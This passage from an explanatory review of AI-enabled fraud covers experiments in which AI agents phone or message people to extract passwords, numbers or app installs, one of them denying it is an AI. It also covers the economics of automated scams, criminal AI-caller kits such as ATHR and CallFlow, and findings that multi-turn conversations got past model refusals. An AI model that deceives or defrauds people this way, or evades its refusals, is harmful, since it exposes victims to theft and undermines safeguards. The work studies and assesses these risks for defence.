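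In a side experiment by Ren and colleagues, the payment rate depended heavily on which model played the victim. They kept DeepSeek-V3 as the fraudster and changed only the model that played the users. With Qwen-2.5-32B as the victim, 46% of private conversations ended in payment, compared with 10% for Qwen-2.5-72B and none for DeepSeek-V3. Nobody knows which of these models, if any, behaves like a person, so the rates can't be used to predict how often people would pay.

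In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, each model played both seller and buyer, so a low score could come from a reluctant seller or a wary buyer. Squire warns against comparing the rates with those of real people. The buyers' instructions set out what would make them pay, so the test measured how often a seller found a reassurance that the researcher had already chosen. For example, the cautious buyer needed one of a few reassurances, such as the option to pay half now and half on delivery.

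Long conversations pose a similar difficulty. When Ren and colleagues let private chats run for 40 rounds instead of five, the share that ended in payment rose from 11% to 60% for DeepSeek-R1. Part of the rise is automatic, because a longer chat offers more chances to pay. The researchers suggest that long dialogues may also weaken a model's ability to recognise fraud, which may not happen to people in the same way or at the same speed. The rise may therefore not reflect the slow growth of trust on which romance-baiting depends.

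Simulated victims also make mistakes that no person would. When Muse, a model from Meta, played the seller, it sometimes dropped the role to warn the buyer about the scam. In one conversation the buyer, also played by Muse, mistook the warning for an attempt to tamper with its instructions, ignored it and paid. Muse buyers reasoned this way about warnings in 35 conversations. Developers train models to distrust text that tries to redirect them, and here that training led buyers to distrust real warnings.

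Simulations may also underestimate how well a scam works on people when it exploits loneliness or worry about a grandchild, since a program has neither. But a person can hang up and ring the bank, while Squire's buyers could not contact anyone outside the chat.

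## Do real people trust and obey these agents?

Three experiments have tested AI callers and correspondents on real people. Each measured a compliance rate, the share of people who did what the caller or correspondent asked, or said they would. The overall rate for the AI was 52% among volunteers who played an office worker and took live phone calls from ViKing, 46% among volunteers who exchanged messages for a week with an agent they took for a person, and 16.5% among a large sample of American adults who judged recordings or transcripts of scam calls. These rates are not directly comparable because the experiments asked people for very different things.

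### Phone calls to a pretend secretary

*Sounds Vishy* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the ViKing paper, reports the results of ViKing's calls to 240 people. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played a secretary at an invented company and could consult a web page of company details. Some details were public, such as the address, and others were sensitive, including managers' direct phone numbers and the secretary's password and Social Security number.

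ViKing phoned each person three times. Two of the calls were harmless, such as one from a courier with a parcel to deliver. In the other, ViKing tried to obtain one piece of sensitive information. It posed as the head of a partner company to get the chief executive's number, as IT support to get the password, or as the personnel department to get the Social Security number. The participants did not know that the callers were AI or what the real purpose of the calls was.

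The researchers ran the experiment in four rounds, each with 60 new people and a stronger warning.

| What the researchers told the participants | How many disclosed the information |
|---|---|
| Act professionally as a secretary | 46 of 60 (77%) |
| Do not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 (58%) |
| The same, with examples such as direct phone numbers and passwords | 23 of 60 (38%) |
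| The same, plus news that fraudsters had already targeted the company by phone | 20 of 60 (33%) |

In all, 124 of the 240 participants (52%) gave ViKing what it requested. The 77% in the first round is the least informative figure, because nobody had told those participants to keep anything secret, and a secretary who puts a business partner in touch with the boss may just be doing the job.

The general warning did almost nothing to protect the chief executive's phone number. Of 20 people, 18 gave it out before the warning and 17 did after it. When the researchers listed direct phone numbers among the things to protect, only 8 did. The general warning did more to protect passwords, presumably because people already knew that passwords are secret. It cut disclosures from 14 of 20 to 8, and the list of examples cut them only to 7.

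The decline over the four rounds is far too large to be due to chance, although the last drop, from 23 people to 20, could easily be. The researchers ran the rounds one after another and did not assign people to warnings at random, so differences between the groups may explain a little of the decline.

Of the 116 people who did not disclose the information, 61 refused outright. Another 48 stalled, for instance by offering to transfer the call or asking for an email. ViKing then hung up, but a determined fraudster could have accepted the transfer or tried again the next day. Three people deliberately gave false information, and technical faults spoiled the remaining four calls.

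Successful calls averaged 92 seconds, compared with 109 for all calls that sought sensitive information. Figueiredo and colleagues suggest that a longer conversation gives people more chances to notice the deception. But ViKing ended the call once it had the information, so success would have shortened the calls anyway.

The main weakness is the role-play. Participants earned £12 an hour for playing a helpful employee, and the password they gave away was not their own. Someone protecting a real account might be much more careful, or might be more frightened by a supposed security problem and act faster. Figueiredo and colleagues say their rates cannot be applied directly to the real world.

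The sample was also unusual. Of the 1,099 people who responded on Prolific, 801 never completed the study. Most withdrew without giving a reason, although judging by the website's logs, many had apparently opened several studies at once. The 240 people included in the analysis were 37 years old on average. The researchers found no significant effect of age, but only two participants were over 65, so they could hardly have detected an effect among the elderly. That is a serious gap, because older people bear a large share of the reported losses.

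To compare ViKing with a person, the researchers hired a professional ethical hacker, someone whom organisations pay to test their defences. The hacker asked 20 further participants for their Social Security number under the strongest warning and got it from 10 of them, while ViKing had got it from 8 of 20. The difference is not statistically significant, which Figueiredo and colleagues take as a sign that ViKing can perform comparably to a professional. With groups of 20, however, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 40 percentage points for the hacker to a lead of about 20 for ViKing, so they show only that ViKing was not hopeless compared with a professional.

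### A week with two partners

Gressel and colleagues ran a week-long experiment to test whether their WhatsApp agent could win people's trust. They enrolled 32 volunteers from a university community and its networks, and told them the study was about how people form relationships online. Each volunteer was to spend at least 15 minutes a day messaging each of two partners.

One partner was the agent, which denied being an AI if asked. The other was a person recruited from the university, who had six hours of training in scammers' methods and chatted as part of their regular work. Both had the same kind of daily agenda and kept the conversation platonic.

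At the end of the week, the volunteers filled in standard questionnaires about trust and closeness for each partner. The agent's overall score was higher (p = 0.007), meaning that if people trusted both kinds of partner equally, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in a thousand.

The agent scored significantly higher on emotional trust (p = 0.004) and on the feeling of connection during conversations (p = 0.020). It also scored higher on reliability and on trust in online communication, but those differences were not significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

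The volunteers sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the agent. One called it "a very good listener", and another found its company "almost addictive". An agent is available all day and can keep a conversation going indefinitely, so some of the extra trust may come from extra conversation. The result would still be just as relevant to fraud, because a criminal's agent would have the same advantage.

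On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install an app. Only 22 volunteers finished the study, and the agent persuaded about 10 of them (46%), while the human partner persuaded about 4 (18%). Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but this depends on how many people installed both apps. An exact test for paired data gives a p-value below 0.05 only if all four people who installed the human partner's app also installed the agent's. If even one of them did not, the p-value is at least 0.07.

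The two partners also recommended different apps, each with its own pretext. The agent suggested a productivity app, and the human partner suggested a puzzle app. Some volunteers may just have preferred the productivity app. The researchers could have removed this doubt by swapping the apps for half of them.

Ten of the 32 volunteers dropped out because they lacked the time or the interest. Their absence probably makes both the agent and the human partner look more persuasive than they were, since someone who is bored by the chats is unlikely to install an app for either one. Counting all ten as refusals lowers the rates to 31% for the agent and 13% for the human partner. The instruction to chat every day will also have kept some volunteers in the conversation. A real scammer can't give that instruction and loses many targets after the first few messages.

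The human partners in the experiment had never defrauded anyone, but two news reports from August 2026 presented the result as a comparison with scammers (Prada, 2026, *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers, Study Finds*; Gaetano, 2026, *Study finds bots more effective scammers than humans*). Gaetano's article also describes the app as "sketchy", although it was harmless. Gressel and colleagues point out that their recruits lacked the months of practice and the desperation of forced workers, and expect a real syndicate to do better. However, scam workers often handle dozens of chats at once, so they may have less attention for each victim than these recruits did.

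The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that an agent can win the trust of people who believe it is human, at least for a week. It gives much weaker evidence that an agent is better than a person at turning that trust into obedience. Installing a free app is a small favour compared with moving savings to a trading platform, and the researchers say that their 46% figure does not predict financial loss.

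### Recorded calls and a sister in distress

The largest of the three experiments has the most reliable numbers but the least realistic situation. For *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks* (2026), Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues recruited 4,100 people to represent American adult internet users. Each person heard a recording or read a transcript of one call, then answered questions about it on five-point scales. The researchers also interviewed 12 people at length. Four of the eight authors work at Meta, which makes one of the six voice models in the study.

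The scam calls used five scenarios: one about a Mastercard account, one about a Gmail account, one asking for a donation, one involving the police and a grandmother, and one featuring a sister in distress. Human speakers recorded some of the calls for comparison, and some participants heard harmless calls instead.

The overall compliance rate of 16.5% counts participants who answered "unsure" as well as those who answered "yes", so fewer said they would do as the caller asked. Counting the unsure is defensible because a live caller would keep pressing someone who hesitated, but the figure is best read as the share of participants who did not rule out complying.

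Compliance depended heavily on the story. The sister in distress, spoken by a cloned voice, had the highest compliance rate, at 36.1%. The odds of compliance, meaning the number of people who complied for each person who did not, were 5.33 times as high for the sister as for the Mastercard call, which puts the Mastercard rate at roughly 10%. The donation and grandmother scenarios had about three times the Mastercard odds, and the Gmail call did no better than Mastercard. People may have learned to distrust calls about their accounts because they have received so many of them.

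Human callers did well with the same kinds of story, with rates of 32.6% for the donation request and 24.1% for the grandmother scenario. The 37 versions of the calls averaged only about 110 participants each, so the margin of error on the cloned sister's 36.1% is about nine percentage points either way. It is therefore uncertain whether the cloned sister outperformed the human who asked for a donation.

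In the harmless calls, participants rated Sesame, one of the models, and a cloned voice from ElevenLabs as human-like as a real person. Ratings of every kind fell when the call was a scam, for transcripts as well as recordings, so the request itself made people suspicious, whatever the voice sounded like.

Heiding and colleagues found that the best predictor of compliance was how persuasive participants thought the caller was. This mattered more than how human the voice sounded, whether participants believed the caller was a person or an AI. The result suggests that fraudsters would gain more from a better story than from a more human voice. But the same people rated the caller's persuasiveness and said whether they would comply, and these are nearly the same question. Someone who has decided to comply will naturally rate the caller as persuasive. A firmer test would vary the wording and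 the voice independently and measure which changed people's decisions more.

Nobody in this experiment received a call. Participants knew they were answering a survey and could think for as long as they liked, with no caller waiting for a reply. The sister was not their own, so a cloned voice could not make them recognise somebody, as it does in a real fraud. These differences suggest that the rates are too low. However, participants risked nothing by saying they might send money, and some who said so would have called a relative or the bank first, which suggests that the rates are too high. The survey is better evidence about which stories work than about how many people would lose money.

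*It Really Worked!* came closer to a real call, but on a much smaller scale. Researchers worked with seven pairs of relatives or friends to recreate a scam call from a trusted number in a cloned familiar voice. They studied how people experienced and responded to the call. The sample of 14 participants is too small to estimate how often such a call would succeed.

### Can people tell that the caller is an AI?

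The survey participants correctly identified an AI voice as AI 70.3% of the time, but they correctly identified human recordings as human only 24.3% to 45.8% of the time. A listener who answers "AI" to nearly everything will do well on the AI voices and badly on the human ones. If the two kinds of voice had been equally common, overall accuracy would have been between 47% and 58%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Heiding and colleagues conclude that people were suspicious of callers in general and had little ability to detect AI.

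Experience with AI did not help participants identify AI callers. Those who never used AI identified them 54% of the time, compared with 51% for those who used it often. When participants had only transcripts and could not hear a voice, accuracy was 53%.

People in the other two experiments seem to have done better. After the calls, Figueiredo and colleagues told their 240 participants that the callers had been AI and asked when they had begun to suspect it. 135 said immediately and 62 said after a few exchanges (82% in total), while only nine said they never had. But ViKing made every call, so there were no human callers for participants to wrongly suspect. Some may also have remembered a suspicion only after being told that the callers were AI.

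Even if those answers are accurate, suspecting an AI did not stop many participants from giving ViKing the information. In total, 124 participants disclosed it, and at most 43 had failed to suspect an AI early on, so at least 81 disclosed it despite saying they had suspected an AI from the start or soon after. Honest companies also use automated voices, so hearing one does not prove fraud. One participant, who worked at an IT company that never gives out its chief executive's direct number, gave it to ViKing anyway and wrote afterwards, "I wasn't sure I did the right thing."

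Research on older phone scams fits this pattern. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, cites earlier work in which people often complied with a caller while voicing suspicion. It also cites evidence that live interaction makes people more likely to comply, which is another reason to think a survey that uses recordings understates the risk.

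In the week-long chats, several volunteers had moments of doubt, but nearly all of them decided that the partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers picked the right one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were. Hindsight bias can explain why the volunteers felt that they should have known, but not why so many were right, since guessing would have given about 11 correct answers. The agent must have left real clues, which people could use once they knew that one partner was an AI and could compare the two. Fraud victims aren't told that one of their contacts is an AI, and they have no second partner for comparison.

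### Clicks on phishing emails

Email experiments are useful because they can reach people during an ordinary working day. Most test spear phishing, in which the sender tailors a fraudulent email to one recipient. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 101 people recruited mainly around universities. An AI system searched the web for information about each target and wrote an email. Of the people who received these emails, 54% clicked on the link. The click rate was also 54% for emails by human experts, 56% for AI emails that a person had improved, and 12% for generic phishing emails.

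Each of the four groups had about 25 people, so a result of 54% has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points. The identical figures therefore do not prove that AI and experts are equally good. The recruits had also signed up to receive what the researchers called targeted marketing emails, so they were expecting messages that matched their interests.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, by Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, describes a far larger experiment. The researchers sent emails to about 7,700 people at a partner university as part of its phishing training. Generic emails had a click rate of 3.9%, whether a person or a model had written them. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by a model and 24.2% for those personalised by people.

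In both experiments, AI personalisation made phishing much more effective. Their results differ on how AI compares with people, partly because Czybik and colleagues used only models they could run on their own computers and gave them at most five web pages about each target. They describe their result as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

Better models and richer profiles will explain some of the difference between 54% and 10%, but so will the recruits' expectation of receiving interesting emails. The people who took ViKing's calls and those who chatted for a week had also volunteered, so their compliance rates may be inflated in the same way, by an unknown amount. Neither email experiment can supply the missing evidence, because a click is only the first step of a fraud and involves no conversation or payment.

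### Why no experiment ends in a real loss

No study has measured how often a live conversation of many turns between an agent and an unsuspecting person ends with that person losing money, which is the event that matters most for policy. ViKing and the week-long chats involved live conversation, but the participants knew they were in a study. The university emails reached people at work but involved no conversation. All of these studies stopped before anyone could lose anything.

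The reason is mainly ethical. University researchers who experiment on people need approval from an ethics board. Participants can normally accept a risk only if they know about it, but a person who knows about a fraud is no longer deceived by it. Boards do allow researchers to hide the purpose of a study, but they expect the risk to be small. Theft doesn't meet that condition, because refunding the money afterwards would not undo the fright, the shame or a missed rent payment.

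The ethics board approved the deception in the week-long chats because the risks were no greater than those of everyday online messaging, telling participants about the AI would have ruined the experiment, and no method without deception could have answered the question. The researchers had to tell participants the truth immediately afterwards and let them delete their data. During the week, software scanned the messages for signs of distress, a person reviewed the chats twice a day, and staff had rules for stopping a conversation and referring someone to counselling.

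No such emergency occurred, but after learning the truth, one volunteer wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real". Gressel and colleagues had kept the study to seven days partly to limit that kind of harm, and had screened volunteers for severe distress before it began. The screening was responsible, but it excluded some of the most likely victims, because scammers look for lonely and vulnerable people.

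Figueiredo and colleagues instead solved the problem by inventing all of the sensitive information. Their participants had also agreed in advance to take part in studies that involve deception. The data protection office, the security team and the administration all helped plan the university emails.

Ethics review does not always rule out surprise calls. *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams* (Tu, Doupé and colleagues, 2019) describes ten telephone phishing experiments on 3,000 people at a university, none of whom knew about the study beforehand. A false caller ID made people significantly more likely to reveal their Social Security numbers. The study predates today's agents, but it suggests that an ethics board might approve unannounced calls by an agent if the request were harmless and the researchers kept none of the information. Such an experiment would remove the role-play and the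 volunteers' expectations, which are the biggest reasons to doubt ViKing's results.

It would still stop short of the payment. Evidence about actual losses has to come from victims, banks, the police and the criminals themselves.

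## Does automated fraud pay, and do criminals use it?

A criminal group that already has people to make calls and write messages has a financial reason to replace them only if agents earn more. Under researchers' assumptions, an AI caller can make a small profit, but a human caller on a very low wage can make a larger one. Accounts from Southeast Asian scam compounds mostly describe people who use AI all day. By 2026 criminals were also selling software with a built-in AI caller, but the people who found it have not published how many people it defrauded.

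### What a call has to earn

The profit from an automated phone scam follows from one formula:

profit = number of calls × (success rate × gain per success − cost per call) − cost of building the system

The part in brackets is the average profit per call. If it is negative, every call adds to the loss, but if it is positive, even by a cent, enough calls will repay the cost of building the system. Suppose one call in 1,000 succeeds and brings in $450. The average call then brings in 45 cents, so it has to cost less than that. Five minutes of a person's time at $20 an hour costs $1.67, which is far too much.

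AI calls were already close to that limit in 2024. Fang and colleagues estimated that their voice agent cost under $0.75 per successful scam on average, counting only the fees for using the model. Four of their five scams cost between 12 and 28 cents. The fifth, a bank transfer, cost $2.51, mainly because the agent had to process the long code behind the bank's web pages.

That average leaves out the failed runs, which were 16 of the 25. If a failed run cost as much as a successful one, each success cost about $1.80. The figure would be higher with real victims, because the researcher who played the victim always cooperated. If 99 out of 100 people hung up, those calls, at five cents each, would add about $14 to the cost of a success, which is still very little compared with the contents of a bank account.

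Figueiredo and colleagues estimated that a call by their agent, ViKing, cost about $0.39. A successful call cost between $0.50 and $1.16, depending on the agent's success rate. Speech synthesis accounted for 72% of the cost, so a scam conducted in writing would avoid most of it. A call in the experiment counted as successful if a volunteer disclosed an invented password or number. A real fraudster would still have to turn the information into money.

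### A human caller against six voice models

Heiding and colleagues surveyed 4,100 Americans about scam calls and used the results to compare the profits of human and AI callers. SmarterArticles' *The AI Fraud Factory* (2026) lists the main assumptions. The human caller earns $34.55 an hour, the average American wage outside farming, and makes twelve five-minute calls an hour. Each victim loses $450. Only 0.6% of the people the caller persuades actually pay, which was the lowest conversion rate the researchers could find in any legitimate industry.

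On these assumptions, the human caller loses about $27 an hour, because the calls bring in roughly $7.55, far less than the wage. Three of the six voice models also lose money because they are expensive to run. The other three make between $1 and $3 an hour.

The criminal must also recover the cost of building the system. Heiding and colleagues assumed 260 hours of work, or five hours a week for a year. At $62 an hour, a typical wage for a machine learning engineer, that comes to $16,120. The table shows how long each profitable model would take to earn this back on a single phone line. The last column shows the same for a system that takes a tenth of the time to build and so costs $1,612.

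| Voice model | Profit per hour | Days to recover 260 hours of work | Days to recover 26 hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | $2.97 | 226 | 23 |
| Gemini | $2.38 | 282 | 28 |
| Sesame | $1.03 | 655 | 66 |

These are days of continuous calling. Few people answer the phone at three in the morning, and a system that called for only eight hours a day would need three times as long. If the system took 260 hours to build, it would need nearly two years with ElevenLabs and more than five with Sesame.

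The shorter building time is probably closer to the truth now. Fang and colleagues' 2024 agent needed 1,051 lines of code, most of them to handle the live voice connection, and AI can now write much of such a program. According to a report by the security company Human Security, described in *Researchers Warn of AI-Enhanced Phone Fraud Ecosystem* (Muncaster, 2026), automating a web browser reliably used to take engineering skill but now takes only a request in plain language. A criminal who can build the system in 26 hours recovers the cost within a month or two, even on one line. But the three models that lose money on every call would still lose money, however quickly the system was built.

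The number of lines matters even more than the building time. A human caller can hold only one conversation at a time, but a criminal can build an agent once and run it on many lines. With 30 lines, a criminal using any of the three profitable models would recover the full $16,120 in 8 to 22 days. Keeping those lines busy would require 360 people to answer every hour, around the clock, so the supply of phone numbers and of people willing to pick up would soon limit the operation.

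### How far to trust the result

The profit estimates depend heavily on the assumption that 0.6% of persuaded people pay. In the survey, 16.5% of participants said they would or might comply, so about one answered call in 1,000 produces a payment, or one every 84 hours on a single line. Heiding and colleagues chose a low figure to avoid overstating the profits of AI, but it also makes human callers look unprofitable. The human caller on an American wage would break even if a little under 3% of persuaded people paid, and would make about $41 an hour if 6% did.

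People committed phone fraud for a living long before voice models existed, so either their calls bring in more than the calculation assumes or their labour costs much less than $34.55 an hour, and probably both.

Other assumptions make automated fraud look more profitable than it may be. The 16.5% comes from a survey and includes people who were unsure. Twelve five-minute calls fill the hour, leaving no time for unanswered calls. Criminals also have to buy phone numbers and lists of targets and pay somebody to launder the money. Together, these factors could easily eliminate a margin of $1 to $3 an hour.

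The choice of an American wage matters most for the comparison between people and AI. If a human caller brings in $7.55 an hour, any lower wage leaves the criminal a profit. Heiding wrote in an online comment about the study that a worker in the Philippines earning $2 an hour would still be more profitable than the AI voices, although he expected that to change in the coming years. On the assumptions above, this worker would earn the criminal about $5.55 an hour, nearly twice what the best voice model would.

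Cheaper AI might not be enough to reverse that order. At a compliance rate of 16.5%, an AI line brings in about $5.35 an hour, so even with a free voice model it would earn slightly less than the $2 worker. The difference is too small to rely on, particularly as the human and AI recordings used different mixes of stories. But it suggests AI callers would have to become more persuasive as well as cheaper to beat such a worker on a single line.

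AI callers may be worth using even if they are less profitable than human workers. A syndicate can run out of people who speak good English or places to house them. Once all its workers are busy, an extra AI line that earns $1 an hour is still worth having. Someone working alone has no workers, so the relevant comparison is between an AI caller and no caller.

AI has a clearer economic advantage in email than in phone calls. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier version of the 101-person email experiment by Heiding and colleagues, estimated that AI made phishing up to 50 times more profitable. It applied the same kind of calculation to American and foreign wages and to several conversion rates, and AI did better in most cases. Heiding says that in email, AI is more cost-efficient than even scammers in poorer countries.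 Email doesn't require a synthetic voice or anyone to stay on the line. But as with the phone calls, the researchers had to assume how many of the people who clicked would lose money.

In its fraud assessment of March 2026, INTERPOL estimated that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable as traditional methods, according to SmarterArticles. "AI-enhanced" can describe a human scammer who uses a translation program, so the estimate is weak evidence about agents. AI also may not have caused the difference, because large, well-organised groups may both make more money and adopt new tools sooner.

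### What insiders said about AI in scam compounds

The best evidence about actual use comes from interviews by Gressel and colleagues. Between 2022 and 2025 they spoke to 145 insiders, whom they found mainly through charities and networks of survivors. Most (115) were low-level scammers, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. To protect interviewees, the researchers took notes rather than recordings.

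All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI used ChatGPT daily. The practices the researchers classed as "routine", which at least three quarters of these insiders described, included polishing, translating and drafting messages, and swapping faces in short video calls. Those they classed as "emerging", which fewer than 35% described, were closer to automation. Some operations used a model to vary the opening messages, and a few had begun trials in which one worker used a model to write to several victims at once.

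Even in those trials, a worker remained in charge of the chats. Insiders said that no operation they knew of had moved to full automation, mainly because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paid access to a language model.

Software could cost more than a person. Trafficked workers earn little, and the compounds recover part of their pay by overcharging them for basic amenities. One insider said the managers had billed him for "breathing seaside air". A worker who pastes messages into ChatGPT can use an ordinary consumer account, but an agent usually needs access through the developer's programming interface, or API, which charges by the amount of text. The agent must also process the persona, the summaries and the latest messages again for every reply.

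Gressel and colleagues report the remark about cost without figures for AI or forced labour, so nobody can check it. It also dates from 2025 at the latest. They expect AI to become more competitive as API prices fall and as police pressure on the compounds makes forced labour harder to maintain. Police pressure could be enough to make criminals switch even if AI did not improve, because AI agents don't need compounds that police can raid.

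Cost is probably not the whole explanation, however. In a phone scam that brings in 45 cents per call, a difference of a few cents in cost determines whether the scam is profitable. Romance-baiting victims often lose tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars, so the success rate matters far more than the cost of the conversation. The $50,000 taken from one victim would pay for 25,000 hours of labour at $2 an hour. A syndicate that saved on wages but lost a few such victims to an agent's mistakes would be worse off.

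The syndicates seem to reason this way about extracting money, which they leave to senior specialists because an error then could waste weeks of work. Gressel and colleagues expect people to keep this job even if agents take over the earlier stages. In their week-long experiment, volunteers trusted the agent more than the human partner, which suggests that reliability may be less of an obstacle in those earlier stages.

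The finding that 87% of the staff worked on those earlier stages comes from only one division of about 300 people, while the researchers identified more than 500 suspected compounds in four countries. They reconstructed the division's staffing from floor plans drawn by survivors and data confirmed by personnel officers. The 87% also describes the kind of work people did, not how much of that work an agent could do well enough to replace them.

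The interviews revealed no case of full automation, which is some evidence against it but not conclusive. Most of the insiders had escaped or left forced labour, and an operation run by agents would need few such workers, so it would leave few people to interview. The sample is also small. Even if the 34 people had come from 34 randomly chosen operations, finding no case among them would be compatible with full automation in about 8% of all operations.

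More recent accounts support this. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Eric Huber, who investigates criminal groups for TD Bank, demonstrated software that specialist suppliers offer to scam gangs. *Research reveals how criminal gangs are using AI to improve financial scams* (Witts, 2026) describes one program that drafts replies from a victim's profile and an invented persona, and another that tracks each victim through the stages of the fraud and sets daily targets for workers, who are punished if they miss them. Huber stressed that these tools do not automate attacks but "help some poor person do the scamming". C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that studies illicit networks, also reports that scammers in the compounds are rapidly adopting easily obtained AI tools.

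Huber was speaking about the tools he showed, so his remark does not rule out others. But it shows that suppliers still saw a market for software that helps human scammers, more than a year after the researchers began hearing about trials of automation.

### AI callers for sale

Many criminals will never pay the $16,120 in the calculation, because they can rent or buy a finished system. *AI-as-a-service* (Sandle, 2026) describes a market where criminals mostly share tools, prompts and access to existing AI, and develop little of their own. In 2026, security companies described two products on this market that include an AI caller.

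Abnormal AI's *AI Meets Voice Phishing* (April 2026) describes a platform called ATHR that sells for $4,000 plus 10% of the buyer's profits. The scam starts with an email that looks like a security alert from a company such as Google or Coinbase and asks the recipient to call a number. The platform passes the call to a human scammer or an AI agent. The agent follows a script about suspicious activity on the account, designed to obtain a six-digit verification code. During the call, the operator can change a fake web page on the victim's screen to match the conversation.

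An agent that dials strangers spends most of its calls on people who will never pay. With ATHR, victims make the call after receiving an email. The email is cheap to send and filters out people who don't take it seriously, so the success rate per call should be higher. ATHR's $4,000 price is also well below the cost of building a system in 260 hours. At the hourly profits in the table, and after the seller's 10%, a buyer would recover the price in about 62 to 181 days of continuous calls on one line.

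Abnormal AI saw the sales terms, the agent's script and a dashboard showing 243 interactions and 12 active sessions. Those numbers suggest that somebody was using the platform, although the seller could have filled the dashboard with sample data. Abnormal AI does not report the split between human scammers and AI agents, or how many victims gave up a code. It inferred from the platform's design that one person can run campaigns against several brands without trained callers.

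Help Net Security's *AI platform ATHR makes voice phishing a one-person job* repeats the findings and attributes them to Abnormal AI, so it is not independent confirmation.

The other product is CallFlow, a module that telephones people. The security company Group-IB found it while investigating Balonx Sistema, a kit that criminals rent by the week to steal from customers of more than 20 financial institutions in Mexico. The kit's main part, which is separate from CallFlow, uses fake bank pages that a human operator can control live while the victim types. In CallFlow's calls, a language model writes the lines of a fictitious bank employee called Carolina, and commercial speech services from OpenAI and ElevenLabs transcribe what the victim says and voice her replies.

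Group-IB gained access to much of this because the developers had left code in public view. The investigators saw a control panel, campaigns for several banks and a database of telephone numbers linked to one bank. CallFlow allows 30 simultaneous calls by default, and its code showed that it was still in active development. Managers can secretly listen to calls, so the developers evidently expected people to supervise the AI caller.

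Group-IB writes in its conclusion that a single operator could run "hundreds" of fraudulent calls at once with nobody involved in the conversations. That may be possible with more lines, but its description of the panel supports only 30. Group-IB also states that most victims could not tell the AI caller from a person, but it does not describe any test of this. According to Group-IB, the panel displays daily call volume and success rates, which would show how much criminals use it, but the report does not give the values.

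The best-known number about Balonx is Group-IB's count of more than 1,100 people whose login details or financial information the criminals had collected since October 2025. This count covers the whole kit, so it doesn't measure use of the AI caller either. CallFlow may have called some of those people or none of them.

Group-IB also estimates earnings of 1,728,000 pesos, or about $99,000, from 12 regular users. That is exactly what 12 subscribers would pay in 24 weeks at the kit's higher price of 6,000 pesos a week. The figure is therefore probably the developer's subscription income, and victims' losses could be much larger or smaller.

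Abnormal AI and Group-IB both sell protection against the attacks they describe, and both end their accounts by recommending their own kind of product. Because they gain when customers worry about AI callers, their conclusions about scale deserve less weight than the details they recorded. Their incentive is no reason to think they invented the dashboards or the code, which are specific and would be risky to fake.

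The label "AI-powered" can also mislead, because it is applied to services that still rely on human callers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover AI-powered vishing platform* describes another criminal service, on which human callers play synthetic voice clips to imitate a company's automated phone menu. A count of criminal platforms that use AI voices would include both this service and CallFlow, but only CallFlow replaces the caller.

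Text scams have a similar market. Human Security bought and took apart a kit that criminals use to run large numbers of phones for fake accounts, romance fraud and other schemes. Muncaster reports the company's estimate that $2,790 a month is enough to start such an operation, including AI to manage the conversations. The company says that a bot can sustain hundreds of chats at a time and that this removes the need for compounds full of forced workers.

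The bot's advantage over forced labour is smaller than that suggests. For $2,790, a syndicate could pay five people $2 an hour for about 280 hours each. If each used AI software to keep up 100 chats at once, as Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil described to the Associated Press, the five could handle 500. They would also need phones, software and housing, so the bot may well be cheaper, but not by enough to make every syndicate switch. The kit makes a much bigger difference to a newcomer with no workers or compound.

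### What would show that agents defraud people

A product for sale proves that somebody expects buyers, but not that the product works or that anyone has lost money to it. The FBI's statistics cannot establish either point. *AI is giving hackers an edge* (Bacon, 2026) describes the FBI's figure of $893 million as losses from AI-related crime, but that figure covers every complaint that mentions AI.

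Victims' own accounts have a different problem, which is that the recipient of a message can sometimes tell that a model wrote it but usually cannot tell whether a person chose to send it. In October 2026, the author Russ Poldrack received an email praising his book from somebody posing as David Epstein, a writer of best-selling non-fiction. In *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, Poldrack (2026) recounts how he answered in earnest, received a reply shortly after midnight and gradually became fairly sure that no human was writing the messages. He calls it a campaign driven by a language model. He may be right, since current models are well able to carry out this kind of fraud, but a person who pasted his emails into a chatbot and sent back the answers would have produced much the same text.

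Investigators could use the criminals' own records to separate the two. ATHR logs each call's time, campaign and the agent who took it, and its interface has places for the transcript and the recording. CallFlow's panel tracks calls and success rates. If the police seized such a server, or the developers exposed it by mistake, as happened with Balonx, investigators could count the calls that an AI handled alone and check how many ended in a theft.

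## Which safeguards stop a scam agent?

An agent that defrauds someone by phone needs a language model, a voice, a telephone line and a payment. Different companies control these, and each can interrupt the fraud. Researchers have mostly tested the safeguards around the language model, which work well against blunt requests and open threats but poorly against friendly conversation. Payment delays and call-backs to a known number work the same way whether the scammer is a person or a program, although neither helps much when the victim has trusted the scammer for months.

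### Refusals

Developers train language models to refuse to help people commit crimes. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* explains that Claude, the company's model, learns to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content. Before each release, staff test it with clear violations, ambiguous requests and long conversations.

To stop a scam agent, a model has to keep refusing over many turns. Badhe found that three models refused 84% to 100% of direct requests for a scam, but refused in only 17% to 32% of the conversations that ScamAgent managed, even though a conversation gives a model more chances to refuse. However, the three models are several generations old.

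A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, reports results for single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The model gave a harmless response to 99.53% of them in Anthropic's chat service, which adds safety instructions, and to 94.67% through the API without those instructions. Harmful responses were about 11 times as common through the API, which builders of agents normally use.

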